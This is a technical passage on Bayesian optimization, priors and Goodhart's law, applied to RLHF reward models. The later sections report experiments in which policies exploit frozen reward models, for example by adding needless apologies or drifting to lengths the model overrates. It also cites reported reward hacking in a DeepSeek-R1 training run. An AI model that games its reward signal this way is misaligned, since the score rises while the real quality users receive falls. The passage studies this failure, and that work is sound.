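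In this example, the optimizer could detect without a query that something was wrong, because the scores would have a standard deviation of 3.16 instead of the expected 1.41. But it couldn't determine what to change. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the true values have a standard deviation of 1, a top score of 10.25 implies a true value of about 1.0. If those standard deviations are swapped, the same score implies a true value of about 9.2. Both explanations predict exactly the same distribution of scores, but a single query of the top-scoring option would nearly always show which is correct.

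Queries help even if the optimizer never revises its assumption about the noise. Suppose it keeps measuring the option with the highest prediction until some measured value beats every remaining prediction. By a rough calculation, it would stop after measuring about 40 of the 1,000 options, and regret would fall from 2.2 to about 0.4. It would waste some of those queries, because an optimizer that learned from the first reading would immediately lower all its other predictions.

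So far the wrong prior has made only the prediction wrong, because the correct calculation also ranks the options by score and so picks the same winner. The choice also gets worse when the noise differs between options. Suppose 500 of the options are familiar kinds of answer, which the reward model scores with a noise of 1, and the other 500 are unfamiliar kinds, which it scores with a noise of 3. Engineers might test the reward model on familiar answers, find a noise of 1, and assume the noise is the same everywhere.

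Among the familiar answers, the top-scoring one has an average score of 4.3 and an average true value of 2.15. Extending the search to the unfamiliar answers causes overoptimization, raising the top-scoring answer's average score to 9.6 but lowering its true value to 0.96. An optimizer given both noise levels would discount the unfamiliar scores heavily, choose a familiar answer almost every time, and get a true value of about 2.15.

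Normal noise is also a mild assumption. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the harm from making a measure a target depends critically on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. The *AISC team report* includes a simulation in which each action has its own error size, drawn at random so that most are small and a few are large. The actions with the highest expected value then have moderate scores. At very high scores, the expected value falls back toward the average of all actions, because a very high score most likely comes from an action with a large error. An optimizer with the correct error distribution would avoid the top-scoring actions, while one that assumed equal normal errors would choose them. Ordinary data contain few extreme scores, so they are a poor guide to which assumption is right.

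### Where would a correct prior come from?

Experimenters can sometimes build a useful prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) studies online experiments in which a company launches the product changes that test best. Its data include 167 experiments, each with a second, independent run. Pulling the first raw estimates toward a common prior reduced their average error, measured against the second run, by 12%. A version that adjusted the pull for each experiment reduced it by 21%. But this setting has a long series of similar experiments, and showing that the priors worked required fresh queries in the form of the second runs.

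Mudd and colleagues also describe a limit to the no-disappointment result. The result holds when a company tests many different changes whose true effects one can treat as draws from the prior. It fails when the company tests a single change repeatedly and looks only at the tests that came out well, because the true effect is then one fixed number. RLHF has features of both cases, since many answers compete but there is only one f, and it is hard to say what distribution f came from.

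Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in his 2019 post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He had earlier argued that Bayesian reasoning solves regressional Goodhart, the disappointment that comes from selecting for noise, but in this post he withdrew even that claim. Regressional Goodhart is one of four kinds described in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The others are extremal, where the proxy diverges from the goal at extreme values; causal, where acting on the proxy doesn't affect the goal; and adversarial, where someone else exploits the proxy.

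Demski's main reason is that the proof assumes the prior is objectively correct. A weaker and more common assumption is realizability, which requires only that one of the hypotheses in the prior be true. Demski thinks neither is realistic for a system that is a small part of the world it has to model. Without such an assumption, a Bayesian optimizer can keep overestimating despite repeated evidence that its predictions are too high. He prefers calibration, which requires predictions of a given size to match the average outcome. If options with predictions above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner lowers all such predictions to 0.5 and chooses something else. Making this correction requires the true values of options that scored above 0.99, so calibration depends on the kind of queries that a frozen reward model lacks. Demski adds that calibration gives little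 protection at extreme values that the learner has rarely encountered.

A broad prior can also fail, even if it gives the true function substantial weight. Suppose the optimizer is unsure which of several functions is f, and gives the true one a probability of 0.4. Option P scores 0.5 under every candidate. Option Q scores 0 under the true function and 1 under all the others. The expected value of P is 0.5 and that of Q is 0.6, so the optimizer picks Q and scores 0. This was a reasonable gamble if 0.4 was the right probability, but if the designers chose 0.4 only as a precaution, it didn't work. Demski initially estimates that the true function needs a weight above one half to guarantee that it is considered at all, though he expects plausible candidates to agree on a good deal, which would reduce the problem.

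Stuart Armstrong, whose earlier posts Demski was answering, agreed in the comments that realizability is necessary. He proposed ensuring it by defining human preferences as the output of a specified procedure, so that the correct answer is among the hypotheses by construction. He also objected that the one-half threshold holds only if value grows roughly in proportion to resources. If losing any one important thing greatly reduces total value, and the optimizer's model reflects this, maximizing expected value already favors cautious actions.

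Armstrong worked through such a case in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. It knows five variables that people care about, and it knows that they also care about roughly 100 of the others, but not which ones. Returns diminish, so spending 200 on a variable raises it to only about 14. If the agent maximizes only the five known variables, it raises each to about 14 and leaves the rest at zero. If it maximizes the expected value of the lowest variable that people care about, it spreads the budget much more widely. Armstrong also made some variables 40 times as expensive to raise. With 40 such variables, people almost certainly care about at least one, so the agent has to raise all 1,005 together, to about 0.6 each.

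The agent in this example gets no feedback after it acts, so its caution comes entirely from its prior. But Armstrong gave it the complete list of variables and told it how they combine, and he called making such a list an open problem. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), he still favored averaging over possible objectives, and argued that any good reason for a more cautious rule could go into the prior instead. He conceded that the problem returns if the designers leave out a key variable or misjudge what kind of variable it is. Errors in the numerical weights matter much less. So a prior can be inaccurate in some respects, but it has to include the variables that matter, and a reward model trained on a limited range of answers may well have missed some of them.

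The *AISC team report* reaches a similar position from a different starting point. It derives the no-disappointment result and accepts that maximizing expected value under ideal beliefs is the best possible policy, but points out that a real optimizer has only an estimate of those beliefs. Maximizing expected value under the estimate means optimizing a proxy again, which the report calls a second-level Goodhart's law. Adding beliefs about how wrong the estimate is would only create a third level. The best actions also tend to lie far from the designers' data, where expected values depend mostly on the prior. The team thought the prior would have to contain everything the designers know about where the proxy might fail, and said they remained confused about what would make such a prior correct.

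One reader replied that correctness and realizability are problems for Bayesian methods in general, but often don't stop those methods from being useful. The reader recommended conservative priors, with proofs of how much harm could follow under realistic conditions. The team itself expected Bayesian reasoning to reduce the damage, because the estimated beliefs leave a smaller gap to close than the raw proxy does. The example with familiar and unfamiliar answers supports this. An optimizer that guessed a noise of 2 for the unfamiliar answers, when the truth was 3, would divide their scores by five. The highest prediction among them would then average 1.9, against 2.15 among the familiar ones, so the optimizer would often choose correctly despite the error.

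The report also says beliefs about values are especially hard to handle because "you may not have a reliable way to update these beliefs after deployment". An optimizer in that position depends heavily on its prior and can't find out that the prior is wrong. Another commenter on Demski's post had suggested that an optimizer unsure of what people want should ask them, especially about plans on which its hypotheses disagree. These questions would work much like the queries in Bayesian optimization, so the suggestion doesn't rely on the prior alone. Demski answered that the questions must end at some point, either because the available evidence can't separate the remaining hypotheses or because further answers aren't worth getting. From then on the optimizer relies on its remaining beliefs, and it may still find an unusual plan that scores very highly under most of its hypotheses but terribly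 under the true one.

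## Does every chosen point have to be scored?

If the questions to people must end, as Demski says, it matters how many a search needs and how soon the answers have to arrive. The proof for GP-UCB assumes that the optimizer queries every point it chooses and sees the reading before it chooses again. Many real searches can't meet this assumption. Verma, Dai and Low (2022) give two examples in *Bayesian Optimization under Stochastic Delayed Feedback*. In a clinical trial, side effects appear only after some time. A website can recommend a film in milliseconds, but the user may not act on the recommendation for days.

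Theorists have therefore worked out what happens to the regret guarantee when readings arrive late, go missing, come in a few large batches, or are all taken before the search. The guarantee survives most of these changes, so the argument about missing queries is wrong if it means that someone must score every point the optimizer chooses.

### Late and missing readings

Suppose the optimizer has to choose its next point while Q earlier readings are still on their way. If it reuses the old mean and standard deviation, it picks the same point again and again until a reading arrives. Desautels and colleagues avoid this with a rule that picks the point with the highest value of

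μ_old(x) + √β · σ_new(x).

The mean μ_old uses only the results that have arrived. The standard deviation σ_new also counts the pending queries, since it doesn't depend on their results. The optimizer therefore treats the area around a pending query as already explored and chooses its next point elsewhere.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *On Batch Bayesian Optimization*, explain that this amounts to entering the surrogate's own prediction as the reading for each pending query. Kriging Believer does the same, and its intervals can shrink until they exclude the true value. Desautels and colleagues calculate how much to widen the intervals to prevent this. If the pending readings can have an information gain of at most C, the standard deviation at any point has shrunk by a factor of at most e^C, so multiplying every width by e^C makes each interval at least as wide as it was before the pending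 queries.

At point B in the earlier example, where the true value was −0.5, one made-up reading narrowed the interval from [−0.5, 3.5] to [0.61, 2.39]. The information gain of a reading there is ½ · log(1 + 1/0.25) = 0.80, and e^0.80 is about 2.24. Widening the narrow interval by that factor brings it back to [−0.5, 3.5], which includes the true value.

Widening the intervals also raises the limit on regret by a factor of e^C, and for common kernels the simplest choice of C makes this factor grow at least in proportion to Q. Desautels and colleagues remove that dependence with an opening phase, in which the optimizer queries the most uncertain points and uses none of the results until the phase ends. After enough of these queries, Q more can't add much information, so C stays below a constant that doesn't depend on Q. The delay then adds the regret of the opening phase to the limit and multiplies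 the rest by a constant factor. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, that factor is exp((2d/e)^d), which is about 9 in two dimensions and more than 10^32 in four.

Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, remove the opening phase, which they say is often ineffective in practice. They study Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the surrogate's distribution and queries its highest point. Because the draws differ, the pending queries tend to spread out without any special rule. The earlier limit on this method's regret was higher than the limit without delay by a factor of up to about √Q, so a delay of 100 could make the guarantee ten times worse, however long the search ran. In the new limit, the delay adds a separate term instead. For the squared exponential kernel, this term is of order Q ·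 (log Q)^(d+1) and doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so its contribution to the average regret approaches zero as the search continues.

Their proof sorts the rounds by the surrogate's variance at the chosen point, calculated without the pending readings. When that variance is above s²/Q, where s² is the noise variance, the round may have a large regret. This can happen only a limited number of times, because queries at such uncertain points soon use up the available information. When the variance is below s²/Q, the pending readings hardly matter. Even Q readings at the chosen point would at most halve the variance, so the out-of-date surrogate is nearly as good as an up-to-date one and the usual proof still works. Some added regret is unavoidable, since the optimizer has to choose its first Q points without any readings. The new proof doesn't apply directly to Desautels and colleagues'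 rule, whose intervals already contain a factor that depends on Q.

Choosing several points before seeing their results can even help. Desautels and colleagues tested their rule on recordings of leg muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries. The task was to find which of 116 electrode pairs triggered the strongest response. GP-UCB, which received a reading after every query, found the best pair within 200 queries in only 18 of 100 runs. The methods that chose ten pairs at a time found it in roughly 40. Desautels and colleagues attribute this to the first batch, which the optimizer had to spread out because it had no readings yet.

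Verma and colleagues allow some readings never to arrive. Each reading comes after a random delay, and the optimizer stops waiting for it after m rounds. Until a reading arrives, the optimizer records the lowest possible value of f in its place, which for a recommended film would be "didn't watch". If a share ρ of the readings arrives in time, the surrogate estimates ρ · f instead of f. Both functions have their maximum at the same point because readings go missing equally often everywhere. The limit on regret is proportional to 1/ρ, with an extra term for the delay, so there is no limit if no readings arrive in time. If one in ten does, the limit is ten times as high as if all did, but for the squared exponential kernel the average regret still goes to zero.

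### Four updates in a thousand rounds

Li and Scarlett (2022), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, show that the surrogate itself needs very few updates. Their algorithm takes the total number of rounds, T, as given and divides it into batches. It begins with every point as a candidate, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the candidate with the largest standard deviation. Count it as queried, recalculate σ, and choose the next one in the same way until the batch is full.
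2. Query all the points in the batch.
3. Fit the surrogate to the readings from this batch, and give every candidate an interval μ(x) ± √β · σ(x).
4. Drop every candidate whose interval lies entirely below the interval of some other candidate.
5. Start the next batch with the candidates that are left.

Suppose that after one batch in the building with the temperature sensors, the interval is 23 to 25 degrees for the server room and 17 to 21 for a corridor. If both intervals contain the true temperatures, the corridor can't be the hottest place, so the algorithm drops it. Step 1 doesn't depend on the readings, so the optimizer can plan a whole batch before any of the results come in.

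Each batch's size is √(T × the previous size), rounded up, starting from a notional batch of size 1. For T = 1,000, this gives batches of 32, 179 and 424, and a last batch of the remaining 365. A search of a million rounds needs only five batches, because the number of batches grows like log log T. Up to logarithmic factors, regret still grows no faster than √(T · γ_T). For the common kernels, this is close to the best possible rate even for methods that update in every round.

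The sequential proof bounds the sum of the variances at the queried points. Li and Scarlett's algorithm always queries the most uncertain candidate, and a candidate's variance never rises as data come in. So after N queries, the largest variance among the candidates is no higher than the average variance at the queried points, which is at most of order γ_N/N. This bound holds for every candidate, including those the algorithm never queried. A candidate that survives step 4 therefore has regret of at most order √(γ_N/N), and the next batch can have about √(T · N) rounds before its total regret exceeds order √(T · γ_T).

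Step 3 throws away the readings from earlier batches because Li and Scarlett use a narrower kind of interval, and the proof that this interval contains f requires the locations not to depend on the readings. In their experiments, keeping all the readings worked about as well.

Those experiments used two test functions on a grid of 2,500 points, with 1,000 rounds per run. Regret tended to be higher with fewer batches, and in the main comparison GP-UCB had the lowest regret. But on the function with one clear peak, GP-UCB's results varied a lot from run to run, which Li and Scarlett attribute to occasional failures when β is too small. Batches of equal size did much worse than growing ones. With three equal batches, for example, the optimizer uses a third of its rounds before it has learned anything, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

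### Data collected once

Li and Scarlett also study searches in which the number of batches, B, does not depend on T. For the squared exponential kernel, regret then grows as T to the power (1/2)/(1 − 2^(−B)), up to logarithmic factors. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Batches (B) | Updates before the last choice | Exponent of T | Rounds needed to cut average regret tenfold |
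|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1,000 times as many |
| 3 | 2 | 4/7 | About 215 times as many |
| 4 | 3 | 8/15 | About 140 times as many |
| One per round | T − 1 | 1/2 | 100 times as many |

The largest change comes from the first update. With two batches (B = 2), the optimizer collects data once, fits the surrogate once, and then chooses all its remaining points. It doesn't need the readings from the second batch, which arrive after its last choice, and its average regret still goes to zero.

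The size of the first batch explains how this is possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a first batch of N points has a regret of up to about N, since its points may be bad. Every candidate that survives it has a regret of at most about 1/√N, which adds up to T/√N over the rest of a search of T rounds. The total is smallest when the two parts are about equal, at N = T^(2/3), and it then also grows like T^(2/3). A search of 1,000 rounds would measure 100 points, and a search of a million rounds would measure 10,000, or 1% of the points it chooses.

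This is consistent with the earlier finding that regret grows in proportion to T once the queries stop. In that calculation, the number of readings stayed fixed as the search went on. Here, the optimizer takes more readings at the start when the planned search is longer. If it took 10,000 readings and then continued far beyond a million rounds, it would keep losing up to about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, in every round, and its total regret would again grow in proportion to T.

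A policy that trains against a frozen reward model resembles an optimizer in its second batch, because it chooses answers that nobody will score. But Li and Scarlett's first batch covers the whole domain, because the optimizer always queries where it is most uncertain. The comparisons used to train a reward model cover the answers the starting policy tends to give. Collecting ten times as many would make the reward model more accurate on those answers, but might improve it very little on the kinds of answers the policy reaches later.

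Li and Scarlett prove that no algorithm with B batches of preset sizes can beat the exponents in the table by more than logarithmic factors. Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026), in *Batched Kernelized Bandits*, prove nearly the same for algorithms that decide the size of each batch after seeing the previous results. Both proofs use functions that are almost flat except for one small peak, which could be in any of many regions of the domain. With too few readings, the optimizer can't tell which region has the peak, so until the next update it keeps choosing points whose values are below the maximum by about the height of the peak.

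### Readings taken before the search

If only the final recommendation matters, the optimizer can plan every query in advance. In *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021) analyze an optimizer that queries the most uncertain point in each of N rounds and then recommends the point with the highest predicted mean. That point can be anywhere in the domain, so the optimizer may well recommend one it has never measured. With high probability, the regret of this recommendation is at most of order √(γ_N/N), up to logarithmic factors.

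For the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, this matches the known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, and those bounds also apply to algorithms that use earlier results to choose the next query. Using earlier results this way therefore barely improves the final recommendation in the worst case. It does matter for cumulative regret, which grows in proportion to N here because the optimizer keeps measuring points that are clearly bad.

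The method also works without optimism. GP-UCB needs its uncertainty bonus because always querying the point with the highest mean can leave the value of the best point uncertain. If the data cover the whole domain, the surrogate is accurate everywhere before the optimizer chooses a point.

The queries can even be chosen at random, without following the surrogate's uncertainty. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2023), in *Random Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, prove that n randomly drawn points reduce the largest variance in the domain at the same rate, γ_n/n, once n is large enough. The points can come from any distribution that gives every region, however small, some chance of being sampled. They also combined random points with the elimination step of Li and Scarlett's method. On a six-dimensional test function, the combined method took about 1.2 seconds, compared with 120 for the original,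 with comparable regret.

They add that the constant in front of the rate depends on the distribution, which for language models could matter more than the rate. A language model that samples its words at random gives almost every possible answer some probability, so in theory the starting policy comes close to meeting the condition. But if it produces a certain kind of answer once in a million tries, a data set of 1,000 answers has about a 0.1% chance of including one. The reward model's score for that kind of answer would be a guess based on other kinds.

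The argument should therefore require coverage, meaning enough readings of the true objective to make the surrogate accurate in the region the optimizer will reach. These readings can be taken at any time before the optimizer relies on them. The optimizer needs coverage where it ends up to avoid being misled by an overestimate. To come close to the best possible value, it also needs coverage around the best point, or optimism about uncertain points to lead it there.

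### Coverage in many dimensions

Covering the space in advance takes few points in two dimensions. A grid with ten values along each axis needs 10^d points in d dimensions, which is 100 for a floor plan, a million in six dimensions and 10^20 in twenty. Covering text would take far more, because there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000.

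Even a large number of measurements can miss the peak of a very smooth function. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) describes a class of infinitely smooth functions in d dimensions, where d is even. For any set of up to 2^(d/2) − 1 points, some function in the class is zero at all of them but reaches 1 elsewhere. An optimizer that measured only those points couldn't tell this function from one that is zero everywhere. In 20 dimensions this holds for any 1,023 points, and in 100 dimensions for any 10^15.

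Comparing volumes partly shows why. Suppose that each of a million measurements is informative about a cube around it, and that these cubes should together fill half of a 100-dimensional unit cube. Even if they never overlap, each needs sides of about 0.87. Each measurement would then have to be informative about points almost halfway across the domain in every direction at once. *BOCK* (2018), a paper on Bayesian optimization in high dimensions, describes how the data points lie far apart and mostly near the boundary. The Gaussian process surrogate remains especially uncertain there, so the optimizer tends to waste its queries on the edges of the domain.

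The exponents in the table don't show this problem because, for the squared exponential kernel, the dimension appears only in the logarithmic factors. With 10,000 readings in 20 dimensions, the upper bound on γ_T is about 10^20, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. *Understanding the Variance Dichotomy in Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect for functions with a favorable shape. Without noise, the error can shrink exponentially with the number of evaluations, but a constant in the exponential rate is proportional to 3^(−d), which is about 1 in 3.5 billion when d is 20.

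Even updating the surrogate after every query doesn't make high-dimensional search feasible in the worst case. Li and Scarlett's exponents for the rougher Matérn kernels depend on the dimension. With a smoothness parameter of 3.5 in two dimensions, cutting the average regret tenfold takes about 370 times as many rounds with an update in every round, and 3,700 times as many with a single update. In 20 dimensions the figures are about 50 million and 500 million. Updating in every round makes the multiplier ten times smaller in both cases, but neither search is feasible in 20 dimensions. *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (2018) also proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, the number of steps needed to find the minimum of a smooth function with many dips can grow exponentially with the dimension.

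These results are about functions whose best point lies in a tiny region, and a practical search may not face such a function. *A black-box optimization method with polynomial-based kernels and quadratic-optimization annealing* (2025) tests ordinary Bayesian optimization in 5 to 80 dimensions. The ordinary method performed reasonably up to about 20 dimensions on a function with a single valley, and extra dimensions hurt it more on a function with many valleys. *BOCK* also lists two common ways to make high-dimensional problems manageable, which are to assume that only a few directions matter or that f is a sum of simpler functions. Reward models must rely on some structure of this kind, or they couldn't score new answers. It is hard to know whether that structure still holds for a trained policy's answers without scoring some of them.

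Scoring the optimizer's own choices is practical in high dimensions because it is easier than covering the domain. The worst-case results concern true peaks that the optimizer fails to find, but a policy exploits a reward model by following false peaks, which exist in the scores but not in f. Because training leads the policy straight to these false peaks, scoring its choices checks the ones it reaches without having to check every place where one might be. In the earlier example with 1,000 options and a badly wrong prior, measuring the 40 or so most promising options reduced regret from 2.2 to about 0.4.

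These scores also provide a safeguard, and the number of readings it needs doesn't depend on the dimension of the search space. If developers measure both the starting policy's answers and the trained policy's answers with a noise variance of 0.25, eighteen independent readings of each are enough to detect a difference of 0.5 at three standard errors. If the trained policy turns out to be worse, the developers can go back to the starting one. This can stop them from releasing a policy that scores better only on the reward model, though it doesn't bring them closer to the best possible policy.

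The number of readings needed to repair the reward model itself is harder to determine. One reading removes one false peak and corrects the scores of similar answers. If many unrelated kinds of answer have inflated scores, the policy can move from one kind to the next, and each kind needs its own correction. The number of readings then depends on how many such errors the policy can reach and how widely each correction generalizes, and the theorems don't determine either one.

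## What happens when the learned score is frozen and optimized hard?

Experiments with frozen reward models show how much damage false peaks do in practice. In many, the true objective rises and then falls while the learned score keeps climbing. In others, the true objective keeps rising for as long as the experiment runs.

### How optimization finds the errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the comparison data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, even though extra words stop helping at some point.

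Suppose, for example, that the true quality of an answer is 4x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words, so quality peaks at 200 words. Suppose also that the data contain only answers of 50, 75 and 100 words, and that the reward model fits a straight line to their quality. The best-fitting line is 0.52 + 2.5x.

| Length | Predicted quality | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3.02 | 3 |
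| 200 words | 5.52 | 4 |
| 300 words | 8.02 | 3 |
| 400 words | 10.52 | 0 |

At the three lengths in the data, the line is off by less than 0.05, so a test on more answers of those lengths would reveal no problem. At 400 words it is off by more than 10. The data don't constrain the score there, because many curves fit the three measured lengths well but give very different scores for longer answers. An optimizer that starts at 100 words improves the answer at first, because score and quality both rise with length up to 200 words. Beyond that, every increase in the score lowers the quality.

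Far from the training data, a learned score can be too high or too low, but optimization favors responses whose scores are too high. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against such a model can raise its score by apologizing more, even when no apology is warranted.

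### The first careful measurement

Measuring the true objective throughout a training run would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model. They used it to score pairs of answers from the starting policy and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. On 90,000 of these labeled pairs, they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then froze each proxy, optimized against it, and scored the results with the gold model.

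They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and most of these runs had no KL penalty. To put both on one scale, they used d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, set to zero for the starting policy, followed these curves:

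best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimization helps at the start, and β describes how strongly the damage builds up.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). (The caption of one figure in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For illustration, take α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, with scores in standard deviations of the gold score:

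| Answers drawn | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

With these values, going from 150 answers to 60,000 loses a third of the gain.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the score is β · d. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.09 when d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4. It returns to zero at a divergence of about 55, where the trained policy is no better on average than the starting one. The formula can't be right very close to the start, since its slope there is infinite, but Gao and colleagues chose it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

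They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when tested up to n = 60,000. Best-of-n sampling never changes the policy's weights, so the decline in its gold scores must come from which answers the proxy selects, rather than from damage that a long reinforcement learning run might do to a policy for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

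Simple noise can't explain the decline either, because the expected true value always rose with the score in the earlier example with 1,000 options. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the lost gain to such noise and connect it with α. They connect β, and therefore most of the decline, with the reward model's failures on answers outside its training data.

Their appendix shows the answers selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the proxy selects "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it selects a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it selects a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge,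 which is the correct answer, so its scores are imperfect too.

### What a larger model or more data changes

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size. Policy size mattered less than they had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

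More comparisons also helped, though below about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons only lowered the loss on new comparisons from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693). Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. New measurements of the gold score therefore improved the reward models much more than repeated training on old ones.

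Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data size, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxies, a + b·√(log M) explained 99% of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Over this 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises by only about 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6.

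Their theory explains why the returns diminish so quickly. It treats the true values of all possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and supposes that a fraction p of these answers suits any given prompt. Then no policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can improve on the starting policy by more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected value is the average. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only like the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence should be about log(pM), because further training adds risk but no gain. Real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones, which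 the theory represents only through p. All of the comparisons also came from the starting policy's answers, and the paper leaves adaptive data collection to future work.

### Newer models and other training methods

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested three methods that train the policy directly on preference data and found similar overoptimization in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, describes reward hacking in a practical training run that used a learned reward model for helpfulness. Performance on complex reasoning tasks also got worse.

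Many newer reward models are language models that compare two answers and output which is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained such judges for creative writing on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. They then froze the judges and used them in online DPO, in which the policy repeatedly generates two new stories, the judge selects one, and training makes the selected story more likely. "Online" refers only to the new stories. The gold judge supplied no new labels during this training, so the reward signal was still frozen in the sense that matters for Bayesian optimization.

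In one run, the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. The policy's Elo rating under the gold judge rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that 302-point gap means the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons against its later self. The policy also ended below the 542 reached by a policy trained with the same judge before any fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning had raised the judge's agreement with the gold labels from about 60% to above 80%.

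That agreement was measured on stories written by people, but by then the policy was generating its own. In a separate comparison of judges saved at different points in their training, one that agreed with 79% of the gold labels produced a better policy than a later one that agreed with 82%. Accuracy on old data therefore does not reliably predict how well a frozen judge will work when a policy is optimized against it.

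Raychev and colleagues also found that, with a reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. This is consistent with the earlier finding that policy size has little effect on where the peak falls, because that finding measured the peak's position in KL divergence, and a larger policy may move further in each step.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar test on general instructions, with a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. When the trained judges gave a score without reasoning first, the policy's training reward kept rising but its score from the gold judge began to fall, which is the usual pattern.

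### The same failure in designing molecules and proteins

In offline model-based optimization, the surrogate predicts a physical property instead of a human preference. The dataset might list proteins with their measured fluorescence, and the aim is to propose a better protein without making any more measurements first. The simplest method fits a neural network f̂ to the data, starts from a good design x₀, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

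x_{t+1} = x_t + η · ∇f̂(x_t),

where η sets the step size and ∇f̂ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the prediction in each input. On the line from the answer-length example, the slope is 2.5 everywhere. With η = 0.1, each step adds 25 words, so twelve steps from 100 words lead to a predicted quality of 10.5 and a true quality of 0.

With neural networks, this can happen even when no single feature changes much. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) explains that these networks are far from smooth, so plain gradient ascent easily finds adversarial examples, meaning inputs that the network greatly overrates. Suppose, for example, that a design has 1,000 numerical features, and the surrogate's slope is wrong by 0.01 in each, upward in some and downward in others. Changing every feature by 0.1 in random directions changes the total error by only about 0.03, because most of the errors cancel.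 Changing each one by 0.1 in the direction that raises the prediction adds up all the errors, for a total of 1. Testing the surrogate on randomly altered designs would therefore hardly reveal the errors that gradient ascent exploits.

Staying close to the data avoids many of these errors but may miss the best designs, because, as *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* points out, the data may cover the region containing them poorly. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) notes that the search will almost certainly reach designs outside the dataset, where a surrogate can give falsely promising predictions. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) observes that ordinary neural networks output a single prediction with no standard deviation,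 so the optimizer can't distinguish a well-supported high value from a guess.

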